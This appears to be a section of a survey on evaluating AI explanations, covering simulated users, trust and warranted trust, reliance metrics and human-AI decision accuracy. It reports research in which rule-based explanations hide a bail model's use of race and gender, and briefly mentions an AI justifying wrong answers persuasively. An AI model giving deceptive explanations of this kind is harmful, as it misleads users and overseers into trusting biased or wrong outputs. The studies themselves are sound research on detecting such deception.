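As in Hase and Bansal's tests, the classifier is wrong on half of the texts, so always answering with the true class would score about 0.5. The original study tested *concept* explanations, which use lists of words to describe patterns in the classifier's internal activity and show how strongly each pattern supports each class. It found that some ways of extracting concepts consistently did better than others.

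Poché and colleagues later repeated the test and added attributions and written rationales. They found much the same ranking, but their controls cast doubt on what the test measures.

Language models can score highly without any information about the classifier. In one control, they received only the task and the class names, with no examples, outputs or explanations, and still scored above 0.7 on several datasets. The classifier was right on half the texts, so even a simulator that gave the true class for all of those would need to match 40% of the classifier's errors to reach 0.7 (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4). Presumably the classifier and the language models make some of the same mistakes.

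Very different explanations could also produce the same score. For dentists, one method described the concept with "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth", while another used "Scholarship", "Ph.D." and "Professor" to describe a concept that counted against the class. Both averaged 0.712 on those biographies. Telling the language model to reproduce the classifier's output, even where it would disagree, generally lowered its scores. Explanations helped most with classes that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, where the language model's own knowledge was less useful.

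ConSim can block this shortcut by renaming the classes "Class_0", "Class_1" and so on, so that the language model has to work out what each label means from the examples and explanations. To test this version, Poché and colleagues created an explanation consisting of the original class name, which links "Class_0" to "surgeon". It contains nothing about how the classifier recognises surgeons, yet it scored higher than every real method. An explanation can therefore score well on the renamed test by revealing what the labels mean.

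They recommend that anyone running such a test should:

- include more of the classifier's errors;
- add an explanation that only leaks the labels, to check that the ranking does not reward leakage;
- use several language models, preferably capable ones, and report each separately;
- repeat the test with enough samples for stable results, and report the size of each effect as well as its statistical significance;
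- choose new or difficult tasks that a language model cannot solve from what it already knows.

The language models in the replication had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason in writing before answering, so more capable models might make better use of explanations. Of the four models tested, three gained slightly from explanations, while Llama-3.1-8B did worse with them.

People can take the same shortcut, so the controls would be useful in human studies too. But the replication involved no people, so it cannot show whether language models neglect explanations more than people do.

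### Predicting a language model from its explanations

Language models can also stand in for people who read another language model's explanations of its answers. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, asked three models questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini then predicted how each model would answer a second question about the same passage, first without an explanation of the original answer and then with one. The test used 1,204 pairs of questions.

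| Explanation of the original answer | Gain in exact predictions (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Reasoning the model wrote before answering | 18 to 24 |
| The most influential sentence in the passage | 10 to 17 |
| A justification the model wrote after answering | 3 to 4 |
| The most influential evidence, which another language model put into fluent prose | 2 |
| The most influential word | −1 to 1 |

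The written reasoning was clearly the most useful, but much of its value may not be specific to the model that wrote it. When Hong and Roth gave GPT-5-mini one model's reasoning and had it predict a different model, the gains shrank only moderately. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama by 24 points and predictions of the other models by an average of 18. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from information about the passage, which would help predict any model that had read it.

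Leakage may be a problem here too. In one example from the paper, the second question is when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the reasoning already includes the fact that the passage does not mention such an office. GPT-5-mini could then correctly predict that the model would decline to answer, without learning anything general about how the model behaves.

Hong and Roth also trained small language models to imitate the larger ones, with and without the larger models' explanations. Among the explanations, only written reasoning consistently improved the imitation. The influential sentences, which had helped GPT-5-mini, did not reliably help in training. The same explanations can therefore rank differently for two simulated users, and Hong and Roth do not establish how closely either ranking would match one based on people.

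### Choosing an explanation with and without people

Simulated users are most convincing as evidence that an explanation or a test does not work. If a predictor has trained on thousands of explanations and still cannot answer a question from them, people are unlikely to do so unless they have knowledge that the predictor lacks. If an empty explanation scores best on a test, the test is faulty for people as well as programs. Success is harder to interpret, because people may not find or understand information that a program can use. For example, Chen and colleagues' agents always found the data bug with SHAP, but people were right only 67% of the time.

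Suppose the lender wants refused applicants to know what to change and is considering four kinds of explanation. It could train a model to predict, from each explanation, whether a given change would lead to approval. If this model does no better with two of the explanations than with the application alone, the lender can drop them without recruiting participants. For the other two, a cognitive model could suggest which mistakes applicants will make, such as remembering that a feature mattered but not in which direction.

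The lender would still have to test both explanations on applicants. CoAX's strategies came from university students with an average age of 23, and someone with little schooling or a long history of refusals may read the same table differently. The lender could not use a simulated user to find out how common each misreading is unless somebody had already measured it in similar people. Testing on applicants could also check the simulation, if the lender wrote down the simulation's predictions before seeing the applicants' answers. If the predictions were wrong, the lender would know not to rely on the same simulation for its next explanation.

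## Trust and when it is warranted

A person can predict someone's behaviour perfectly and still not trust them, so testing whether users can predict a model's outputs doesn't measure whether they trust it. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) gives the example of a boss who always punishes whoever brings bad news. Employees know what this boss will do, so they keep bad news to themselves. Similarly, a loan officer who can predict the lender's model may trust it less because they can foresee some of its mistakes.

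Mayer and colleagues define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone in the expectation that they will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor them. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, applied the idea to machines such as autopilots. They treat trust as the user's attitude that the machine will help them when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. *Trust Us* combines the two definitions, so that a person's willingness to be vulnerable depends on how they weigh this attitude against the risk they perceive.

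Trust is easy to confuse with three other things:

- *Trustworthiness* is a property of the system. A bad system can win people's trust, and a good one can fail to.
- *Reliance* is behaviour, such as following a recommendation that differs from one's own judgement. Israelsen and Ahmed (2018), in *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, describe an experiment in which feedback about a system's performance raised the trust people reported, but their behaviour did not match.
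- *Confidence*, in a distinction that Mayer and colleagues take from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, means expecting things to go well without considering the alternative. Most people leave home every morning without a weapon and never think of this as a choice. Someone who trusts has seen the risk and goes ahead anyway.

Lee and See were mainly concerned with whether trust matches what a machine can do. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted a malfunctioning navigation system too much, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills trusted automated controllers too little and rejected them. Trust is *calibrated* when it matches the machine's capability, and it has good *resolution* when it changes as much as the capability does. Suppose a loan officer's trust in a model is 75 out of 100 when the model is right 75% of the time.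 If the model's accuracy drops to 55% and the officer's trust drops only to 70, the resolution is poor, and the original match may have been a coincidence.

### Trust in a contract

*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi et al., 2023) found no agreed definition of appropriate trust. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović et al., 2021) proposes one of the more precise definitions. It involves a person *H*, a model *M* and a *contract* *C*, a behaviour that *H* expects of *M*. The contract might be that the model predicts correctly or that it does not discriminate by race.

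- *M* is *trustworthy* to *C* if it is capable of keeping to *C*.
- *H* *trusts* *M* to keep to *C* if *H* believes that *M* is trustworthy to *C* and accepts being vulnerable to what *M* does.
- *H* *distrusts* *M* if *H* believes that *M* is not trustworthy to *C* and therefore does not accept that vulnerability.
- *H*'s trust is *warranted* if *M*'s trustworthiness to *C* causes it.

Trust also requires perceived risk, meaning that *H* has to think a bad outcome could happen. For the loan officer, that outcome might be approving an applicant who then defaults.

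Trust is always trust in a contract, so "Do you trust the model?" is an incomplete question, just like "Is it interpretable?" The contract also includes the circumstances. For example, Jacovi and colleagues quote the psychologist Robert Hoffman, who is sure that his word processor will handle simple documents and equally sure that it will crash on long ones.

Distrust involves a belief about the model, so it differs from a mere lack of trust. Someone who has never heard of the lender's model neither trusts nor distrusts it. An officer who distrusts its scores for self-employed applicants believes those scores are poor, and may check those applicants' files by hand. If the scores really are poor, this distrust is warranted, and it lets the lender use an imperfect model more safely.

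### The manipulation test

Jacovi and colleagues propose testing whether trust is warranted by measuring people's trust, changing the system's trustworthiness, and measuring their trust again. Researchers could make the model worse or better, or replace it with one that is always right. The more people's trust changes, the more of it was warranted.

For example, suppose two officers both rate their trust in a model at 80 out of 100. The lender then secretly replaces the model with a much less accurate one. A month later, the first officer's rating is 45 and the second's is 79. Hardly any of the second officer's trust was warranted, even though both officers started with the same rating.

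The definition requires only that some change to the model could in theory affect the user's trust. This is easy to satisfy, since nearly anyone would notice if the model began approving every bankrupt applicant. A useful test needs a change of realistic size and enough time for users to encounter its effects. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) tested trust questionnaires by showing people videos of systems that worked or failed. In one video, a failing chatbot said that 50 is bigger than 5000. A questionnaire that detects people's reaction to such an obvious error might not detect their reaction to a gradual loss of accuracy.

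The people watching these videos also risked nothing, and Jacovi and colleagues argue that an experiment without risk does not measure trust. By their rough measures of effort and stakes, only two or three of the seven datasets in one benchmark for explanations are suitable for studying trust. Researchers can create some risk with money. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), participants judged whether an AI's answers were correct and bet up to 10 cents on each judgement.

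### Trust from reasoning and trust from results

Jacovi and colleagues distinguish two ways of gaining warranted trust. *Intrinsic* trust comes from observing how a model reasons, as when a patient trusts a doctor who cites respectable studies. The user must understand the model's real reasoning and find that it matches their own idea of good reasoning. A small decision tree for a specialist task may be easy to read, but a lay person cannot gain intrinsic trust in it without knowing what good reasoning about the task looks like.

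*Extrinsic* trust comes from observing a model's behaviour, as when a patient trusts a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses. The evidence can be an expert's opinion, the model's performance in use, or its results on a test set. Extrinsic trust is trust in the evaluation, so the test cases must resemble future ones, the recorded answers must be right, and the measure must fit the contract. A model that did well on last year's customers may do badly in a recession, and its overall accuracy is not evidence that it treats groups equally.

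### Where the definition needs a user model

| Part of the definition | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Trustworthiness to a stated contract | The model and the cases it will meet |
| Choice of contract | What the user expects of the model |
| Perceived risk | Which outcomes the user would mind and thinks possible |
| Perceived trustworthiness | The user's mental model of the system |
| Acceptance of vulnerability | The user's decision, if they have one |
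| Warrant | How the user's trust responds when the model changes |

Once the contract is fixed, trustworthiness, like faithfulness, depends on the model *f* and not on the user *h*. Whether trust is warranted depends on both, because a change in *f* can affect trust only through what the user sees, and users differ in how they use what they see. A loan officer who compares scores with later repayments will eventually notice that the model has become worse, while a colleague who never looks at repayments may not.

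Jacovi and colleagues give a case that is harder to classify, in which a user trusts an accurate model because its interface is polished. Nothing goes wrong, but the trust is unwarranted because it would survive if somebody put a worse model behind the same interface. Trust can therefore be reasonable without being warranted. Well-funded teams tend to produce both better models and better interfaces. If four in five polished systems were accurate but only two in five plain ones were, an ideal user who could see only the interface would be right to trust the polished ones more.

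An officer who thinks the model cannot be wrong sees no risk, so by this definition they have what Luhmann calls confidence, not trust. This is odd, since many people would call it blind trust, and the officer will follow the model's mistakes just as a trusting one would. A lender that wants to keep officers from following those mistakes has to look for confidence as well as unwarranted trust.

A loan applicant may have no choice about being scored. Mayer and colleagues point out that people without alternatives may cooperate with someone they do not trust, so submitting an application is not evidence of trust. The definition of distrust also fits this applicant badly, because they may be convinced that the model is unfair but can refuse to be vulnerable to it only by giving up the loan. *Before and beyond trust*, on medical AI, warns that asking people for trust can backfire when they doubt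 they have good reasons to give it, because they will withdraw if they can.

The last case is a model that is right only half the time on a yes-or-no question but is still useful to someone who knows when it is right. Suppose it is right about 40 of 50 salaried applicants and 10 of 50 self-employed ones. An officer who knows this can follow the model for the first group, do the opposite for the second, and be right 80 times out of 100. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trusting a model to be correct means being able to tell when it will be. They also say that an explanation revealing such a pattern can make the model more trustworthy. It seems simpler to say that the model is unchanged and the officer has found a narrower contract that it can meet, such as being right about most salaried applicants.

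### Raising trust without improving the model

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) showed that explanations can make people trust a model that they would reject if they saw how it worked. They asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant a model should use to advise judges on bail. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to consider previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but ignored jail time and failures to appear. The model consisted of readable rules, so they could show people the model itself as well as explanations of it.

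The model and its three explanations were all made of rules. Each explanation gave the same answer as the model on at least 97% of test cases. Forty-one of the students saw either the model or one explanation, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What students saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail and missed court dates | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|
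| The model itself | Yes | No | 9.1% |
| First explanation | No | No | 70% |
| Second explanation | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| Third explanation | No | Yes | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the difference between 9.1% and 88% is too large to be due to chance. The model was the same throughout, so its trustworthiness cannot account for the difference. Trust based on the third explanation would probably fail the manipulation test as well. If the researchers had substituted a model that really did ignore race and gender, the same explanation could have described it, and the students would have had no reason to answer differently.

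An explanation can leave out race and still match the model because other facts about a defendant are correlated with race. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can hide a feature people object to even when it agrees with the model perfectly. In their proof, two features *x₁* and *x₂* always have the same value, and people object to the use of *x₂*. The model predicts "yes" when *x₂ ≥ 0*, while the explanation gives "yes" when *x₁ ≥ 0*. The two agree on every case, but the explanation names a feature that the model never uses.

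The researchers designed the explanations using a simple user model, which predicts that people will trust a machine learning model if the explanation includes the features they want, omits those they object to, and matches the machine learning model often enough. This prediction was wrong for the first explanation, which persuaded 70% of the students who saw it even though it included neither of the wanted features. Leaving out race and gender seems to have mattered most, and the reasons students gave support this.

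In a follow-up, six other students could explore the model through interactive explanations, for instance by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one trusted it. Six people are too few to show that interaction solves the problem, and interaction can only help users who think of the right question.

Explanations of single answers may mislead people in the same way. *When AI Persuades* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI justifies wrong answers in the same style as right ones. An attack counts as successful if people place high trust in a wrong answer.

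### Can anyone trust a machine?

Some philosophers think that people can rely on machines but cannot trust them. In *Limits of trust in medical AI*, Hatherley (2020) compares a burglar who relies on a homeowner to leave at nine every Monday with a patient who relies on a doctor of fifteen years. Both rely on someone, but only the patient trusts the person they rely on. The philosopher Annette Baier explains the difference by the patient's reliance on the doctor's goodwill. On another account, the difference is that the doctor has an obligation to the patient and deserves blame for failing to meet it. An AI system has no goodwill, and if it misses a fatal disease, people blame its designers, the doctor or the hospital.

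Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, accepts that AI can meet a third account of trust, which defines it as a prediction that someone will do something, but argues that this is only reliance. For example, women whose sexist employer treats them well for fear of the law can rely on him without trusting him. If he stopped, they would feel disappointed but not betrayed, as people do when an elevator breaks down. Ryan also worries that calling AI trustworthy diverts responsibility from the companies that make and use it. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group behind the EU's guidelines for trustworthy AI, considers the term "conceptual nonsense", according to *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025).

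Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, reply that something can have obligations without having goodwill. A heart should pump blood because that is its function, and an AI system likewise has a function it should fulfil. The system is trustworthy to the extent that it is disposed to do so. In an example they take from the philosopher Katherine Hawley, a colleague brings extra sandwiches every day. You can predict more sandwiches, but the colleague doesn't owe you any, so you have no right to feel betrayed when they stop. If betrayal means failing to do what one should, rather than what others predicted, an AI system can betray people. Kelp and Simion add that people ordinarily speak of trusting a well-maintained car, and anyone who denies that this is possible has to explain why they are all mistaken.

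J. Adam Carter and Rune Nyrup objected that YouTube's recommender might perform its function of keeping people watching perfectly while spreading conspiracy theories. Kelp and Simion answer that it would then be trustworthy for keeping people watching but not for preventing conspiracy theories. This answer is fair, and resembles trust in a contract, but it means that the recommender has broken no obligation to the viewers it misleads. Any complaint they have is against the company, which was Ryan's point.

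Jacovi and colleagues defend the word "trust" differently. They agree that AI has no intentions, but argue that "trust" describes people's attitude better than "reliance" because people attribute intentions to AI and can feel betrayed by it. Ryan would call this misplaced trust, as he does in response to a similar proposal by the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh. The two positions are compatible, because Jacovi and colleagues describe the user's attitude, while Ryan considers whether it is appropriate towards a machine. Oddly, Jacovi and colleagues' account implies that two officers could expect the same accuracy from a model and accept the same risk, but only the one who thinks of it as a colleague would trust it.

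Other defenders have proposed weaker kinds of trust that people could place in a machine. Hatherley responds in *Data over dialogue* (2025) that none of the proposals he considers keeps trust distinct from reliance or shows that trust in medical AI is more than trust in its developers.

The manipulation test works whichever side is right, since someone who agrees with Ryan can still use it to find out whether people's belief in a system's reliability depends on how reliable it is. The dispute matters more for who has to answer for a broken contract, though the two sides are closer on this than they seem. Jacovi and colleagues chose the word "contract" partly because it implies an obligation on the developer. An applicant rejected by a biased model can hold the developer to that obligation without deciding whether anyone ever trusted the model.

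## Reliance: measuring it and predicting it

A lender can't observe how much a loan officer trusts its model, but it can measure *reliance*, meaning how often the officer follows the model's recommendation when it differs from their own view of a loan application. An officer may rely on a model they distrust if overruling it takes an hour of paperwork.

Researchers usually want to know whether people rely on a system *appropriately*, which they typically define as following its recommendations when they are right and not when they are wrong. Users can't apply this rule, because a user who knew which recommendations were wrong would not need the system. Suppose a model correctly predicts whether a salaried loan applicant will repay 90% of the time, and a loan officer working alone does so 70% of the time. The officer follows the model's recommendation to approve a salaried applicant, who then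 defaults. By the usual definition, the officer over-relied on the model, even though following it was the best choice available.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) argues that this definition also leads to contradictions. In many experiments, people with an AI's help do worse than the AI would have alone, which suggests that they should have followed it more often. Yet researchers find that most of the mistakes came from accepting wrong recommendations, which suggests that people should have followed it less often. The definition also treats a close call and an obvious blunder as equally bad. Guo and Hullman later applied the paper's decision-theoretic approach to explanations.

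### Reliance loss and discrimination loss

Guo and colleagues assume that a person forms their own judgement, *yₕ*, considers the AI's recommendation, *ŷ*, and then makes a final decision, *a*. The *reliance level* is the probability that the person follows the AI when the two differ:

*γ = Pr(a = ŷ | ŷ ≠ yₕ)*

Cases where the two answers agree don't count, because nobody can tell which one the person followed. The *appropriate reliance level* is the level an ideal user would show when choosing between the two answers. People over-rely if their level is higher than this and under-rely if it is lower.

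Someone could follow the AI exactly as often as the ideal user but in the wrong cases. To detect this, the framework compares four scores:

- *R(∅)* is the baseline, the better of always following the AI and never following it.
- *R* is the rational benchmark, the score of the ideal user.
- *Rₘ(γ)* is the best score an ideal user could get if they had to follow the AI as often as the real user does.
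- *B* is the real user's score.

The most that anyone could gain by combining the two sources is *Δ = R − R(∅)*. Guo and colleagues express the real user's shortfall as a share of this gain and split it in two:

*reliance loss = (R − Rₘ(γ)) / Δ*

*discrimination loss = (Rₘ(γ) − B) / Δ*

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss comes from failing to tell apart the cases where the AI is the better guide from those where the person is. ("Discrimination" has nothing to do with unfair treatment here.)

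For example, suppose an officer and a model disagree about whether each of 100 applicants will repay, so one of them must be right each time. The model is right about 45 of the 50 salaried applicants but only 15 of the 50 self-employed ones. Always following the model gives 60 correct decisions, and never following it gives 40. The ideal user follows it only for salaried applicants and gets 45 + 35 = 80, so *Δ* is 20.

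| User | Reliance level | Correct | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 50% | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Always follows the model | 100% | 60 | 1 | 0 |
| Follows it at random, 80% of the time | 80% | 56 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Follows it at random, half the time | 50% | 50 | 0 | 1.5 |

The user who follows the model half the time has the worst score despite a perfect reliance level. All of their loss comes from failing to tell the two kinds of applicant apart. This loss exceeds 1 because they do worse than someone who always follows the model.

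Under the usual definition, even the ideal user would have 20 cases of inappropriate reliance, after accepting five wrong recommendations about salaried applicants and rejecting 15 right ones about self-employed applicants. That would be a misjudgment, because nobody with the same information could do better on average.

The example also shows that moving people towards the appropriate level of reliance can make their decisions worse. A lender might notice that an officer always follows the model and warn them to be more sceptical. If the officer responds by overruling the model in a random half of disagreements, their reliance reaches the appropriate level, but their correct decisions fall from 60 to 50. To help, the lender would have to tell the officer for which applicants to doubt the model.

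The framework works best when researchers record people's own judgements before showing them the AI's prediction, but doing so can change how people behave. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested, either before seeing an AI's prediction or with it already in view. Those who predicted first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. The framework covers only choices between the person's answer and the AI's, so it doesn't suit tasks such as estimating a price, where people often settle somewhere in between. Discrimination loss may arise because a person misjudges either the AI's chance of being right or their own.

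### An AI no better than the people it advises

Many experiments that seemed to show that explanations help used an AI far more accurate than the participants. In the hotel review experiment, for example, participants would have done best by always following the model. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested whether explanations help when neither the person nor the AI is clearly more accurate. They recruited 1,626 people for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from a law school entrance exam. They chose items so that the AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the exam questions, close to how people had scored alone in pilot studies.

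Some participants worked alone. The others saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, and most of them also saw an explanation. Everyone learned the right answer after each review. Those who judged more than 90% of the reviews correctly earned an extra bonus, which nobody could get by always following the AI.

In every condition, people with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. For beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time, and people who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time. Explaining the AI's answer did not significantly improve accuracy further in any task, and for beer reviews accuracy with an explanation was 88%.

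On beer reviews and exam questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. But when the AI was wrong on book reviews, people who saw the explanation were about 5 percentage points more accurate than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the AI's mistakes on book reviews were so obvious that people learned to rely on it less.

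Bansal and colleagues also designed an explanation to discourage blind agreement. When the AI's confidence was low, the explanation also included the case for the second most likely answer. People agreed less often with the uncertain recommendations, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. The researchers point out that doubting the AI helps only if people can then find the right answer themselves.

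Bansal and colleagues thought that explanations led people to over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the exam questions and found that people did follow the AI more often than the ideal user would have, but that this barely lowered their scores. An ideal user who had to follow the AI as often as these people did would have scored almost as well as one who was free to choose. Nearly all of the loss was discrimination loss, so people needed help recognising which questions the AI was likely to get wrong, and an explanation that only made them more sceptical would have done little good.

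This conclusion depends on a demanding benchmark, whose ideal user knows which of the 20 exam questions the AI got wrong. No participant could have known this in advance, so some of their discrimination loss was unavoidable, although Guo and colleagues report that their conclusions also hold with coarsened data. Participants who had the AI's help also gave only a final answer, so nobody knows for certain when each would have disagreed with it.

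### Comparing people and AI with the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 such experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. It analyses 370 effect sizes, each a comparison between conditions.

They measured each difference with Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages. People with an AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). In the reliance framework's terms, the average combination fell short of the baseline *R(∅)*.

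The average hides a large difference. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination was worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments in the analysis used the same design for several tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

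Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. If so, the people who most need an AI's advice are the worst at deciding when to take it. The analysis can't test this hypothesis about discrimination, because average scores don't show which recommendations people followed. Whether the AI gave explanations or stated its confidence made no significant difference.

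The 2024 analysis mostly covered older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, asked the same questions about generative AI, using AI agents to find papers and extract their results. In October 2026, their data contained 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People working with an AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that included the AI's performance alone, people working with an AI again did worse than the better of people alone and the AI alone (*g* = −0.35, from −0.52 to −0.18).

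This time people did gain more from AI that gave explanations. They also gained more when they and the AI worked on different parts of a task, where deciding whose answer to accept matters less. But experiments with these features may have differed in other ways, so neither result proves the feature caused the improvement. The researchers checked only 30 papers themselves at each stage, and used a different AI model to check more.

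### Asking people and watching them

Questionnaires are the most common way to measure trust. They can be as simple as "How much would you trust the responses from this AI chatbot?", rated from 1 to 5. They can show what people expect of a system before they have used it. Unlike a record of decisions, they can also distinguish an officer who follows a model because they believe it from one who follows it to avoid paperwork.

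But answers to questionnaires often don't match behaviour. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 1994 experiment in which information about an expert system helped people judge its reliability but hardly affected their willingness to take its advice. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, 70% of people judging beer reviews found the AI's help useful when an expert had written its explanations, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. The two groups were about equally accurate.

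The simplest behavioural measure is how often people's final answers match the AI's. This overstates reliance, since people would have given many of the same answers anyway. Schmidt and Biessmann (2019), in *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems*, propose a measure that accounts for the true answers, *y*:

*T = I(a; ŷ) / I(a; y)*

Here *I* is mutual information, the number of bits of information that one set of answers provides about another. A value above 1 means people's decisions are closer to the model's outputs than to the truth, which Schmidt and Biessmann treat as a sign of too much trust. For example, a yes-or-no task might have equal numbers of each answer and a model that is right 87% of the time, with its errors split evenly between the two answers. Someone who always follows the model would score 1 / 0.44 ≈ 2.3, and someone who always gives the true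 answer would score 0.44.

Schmidt and Biessmann intended the measure to reflect hesitation too, so they divided both quantities by people's average response time. But in their definition the time appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels out. Also, if a model is always right, *ŷ* and *y* are the same, so everyone scores 1 whether they copied the model or ignored it.

Some experiments record both how people use advice and how much they say they trust it. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people make a decision, see the AI's advice, revise their decision, learn whether they and the AI were right, and then rate their trust from 0 to 10. Researchers can use such data to test whether a person's rating predicts how they respond to the next piece of advice.

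### Predicting reliance from successes and failures

A model that predicts when somebody will follow an AI is a user model, and a system could use it to decide when that person needs more help. Li, Lu and Yin (2023), in *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, built one on the assumption that people move between a few hidden states of trust. It has three parts:

1. A person starts in one of the states, with probabilities that depend on their background and the first task.
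2. After each task they may move to another state. The probability of each move is *P(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, xₜ, eₜ₋₁)*, where *z* is the state, *x* describes the task and what is at stake, and *e* records whether the last recommendation was right and whether the person accepted it.
3. They then accept the next recommendation with probability *P(accept | zₜ, xₜ, eₜ₋₁)*.

Nobody observes the states. An algorithm finds the probabilities that make people's recorded decisions most likely.

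Li and colleagues fitted the model to data from 245 people who each made 20 judgements about whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The AI was right 15 times out of 20, and participants found out immediately whether they had decided correctly. Every correct decision earned 10 points, and every mistake lost 5 points for some participants and 20 for others. The model predicted individual decisions better than several alternatives, including a neural network and a model of people weighing costs against benefits. Removing its information about the last recommendation worsened its predictions the most.

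Li and colleagues found that a model with three states fitted best, and labelled the states low, medium and high trust according to how often people in each accepted the AI's recommendations. Among people who had just accepted a recommendation, those in the high state were 15 percentage points more likely to stay there if the recommendation had been right than if it had been wrong, and those in the medium state were 12 points less likely to drop to the low state. When more was at stake, people in every state were slightly more likely to stay in the same state.

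People in the state labelled low trust who had accepted a recommendation were 19 percentage points more likely to remain there if it had been right. If the state really represented low trust, good advice should have helped them leave it. The participants never rated their trust, so the states may partly reflect something else, such as a habit of alternating between accepting and rejecting recommendations. *When To Seek Help* (2024) gives better evidence that hidden states can correspond to trust. It compares a state inferred from people's behaviour towards a robot with their own trust ratings. The inferred probability of high trust increased with the ratings, though nobody gave any of the three lowest.

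Robotics researchers have also developed models that update trust by a simple formula. In the one from Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, two numbers summarise a person's experience: *α* for successes and *β* for failures. They define a beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability, and the predicted trust is its average:

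*trust = α / (α + β)*

Each success adds *wₛ* to *α*, and each failure adds *w_f* to *β*. These weights differ between people, and for most people failures weigh more. Guo and Yang illustrate the model with *wₛ* = 20 and *w_f* = 50. If someone with these weights has *α* = 100 and *β* = 50, their trust is 100/150 ≈ 0.67. A success would raise it to 120/170 ≈ 0.71. A failure would lower it to 100/200 = 0.5, a change about four times as large.

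If a robot succeeds with probability *r*, trust eventually settles at

*r·wₛ / (r·wₛ + (1 − r)·w_f)*

For a robot that succeeds 90% of the time, this is 18/23 ≈ 0.78. According to the model, this person will underestimate the robot however much experience they get, because they give failures too much weight.

Trust also becomes harder to change as the user gains experience. If *α* were 1,000 and *β* were 500, trust would again be 0.67, but one failure would lower it by only 0.02. An experienced user would therefore be slow to notice that a system had become worse, and much of their trust might fail the test for warranted trust. Guo and Yang assumed that the robot's ability never changes, so they did not test this prediction.

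Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who watched for threats in images from four simulated drones and rated their trust after each of 100 trials. To predict each person's trust, the model learned from the other 38 people's ratings, that person's first ten ratings and every tenth one after that. Its predictions had a typical error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models, which they had modified to use only the drones' successes and failures. The model suited most people, but some people's trust swung up and down unpredictably, and four people almost always reported very little trust.

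Some robotics models work on shorter timescales. *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024) describes one that updates its estimate of a person's trust at every moment of a task instead of only when the robot finishes.

These models need prompt feedback, which loan officers don't get. An officer may not learn that a recommendation was wrong until the borrower falls seriously behind, which can take many months. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their model may not apply in such settings. Guo and Yang's model gives a person only one level of trust at a time, so it can't represent an officer who trusts the lender's model about salaried applicants but not about the self-employed. A lender could use it to forecast how often that officer will follow the lender's model, but not whether they will follow it for the applications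 where they should.

### Language models that express uncertainty

Showing people how sure an AI is might help them tell when it is right. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested several ways of doing this with 192 people, who each answered eight difficult medical questions with the help of prewritten answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. Participants could open the links in an answer or search the web before deciding. One group saw no uncertainty scores, and the other groups saw either one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on the words the model was least sure of.

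| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the AI | Correct | Confidence in own answer (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 66% | 4.25 |
| Whole answer | 66% | 62% | 4.09 |
| Each step | 67% | 65% | 3.96 |
| Each word | 73% | 65% | 4.16 |

None of the scores significantly affected accuracy. Shading uncertain words made people agree with the AI about 6 percentage points more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. The two effects cancelled out because half the answers were wrong. The shading therefore increased reliance on the AI without helping people tell good answers from bad ones.

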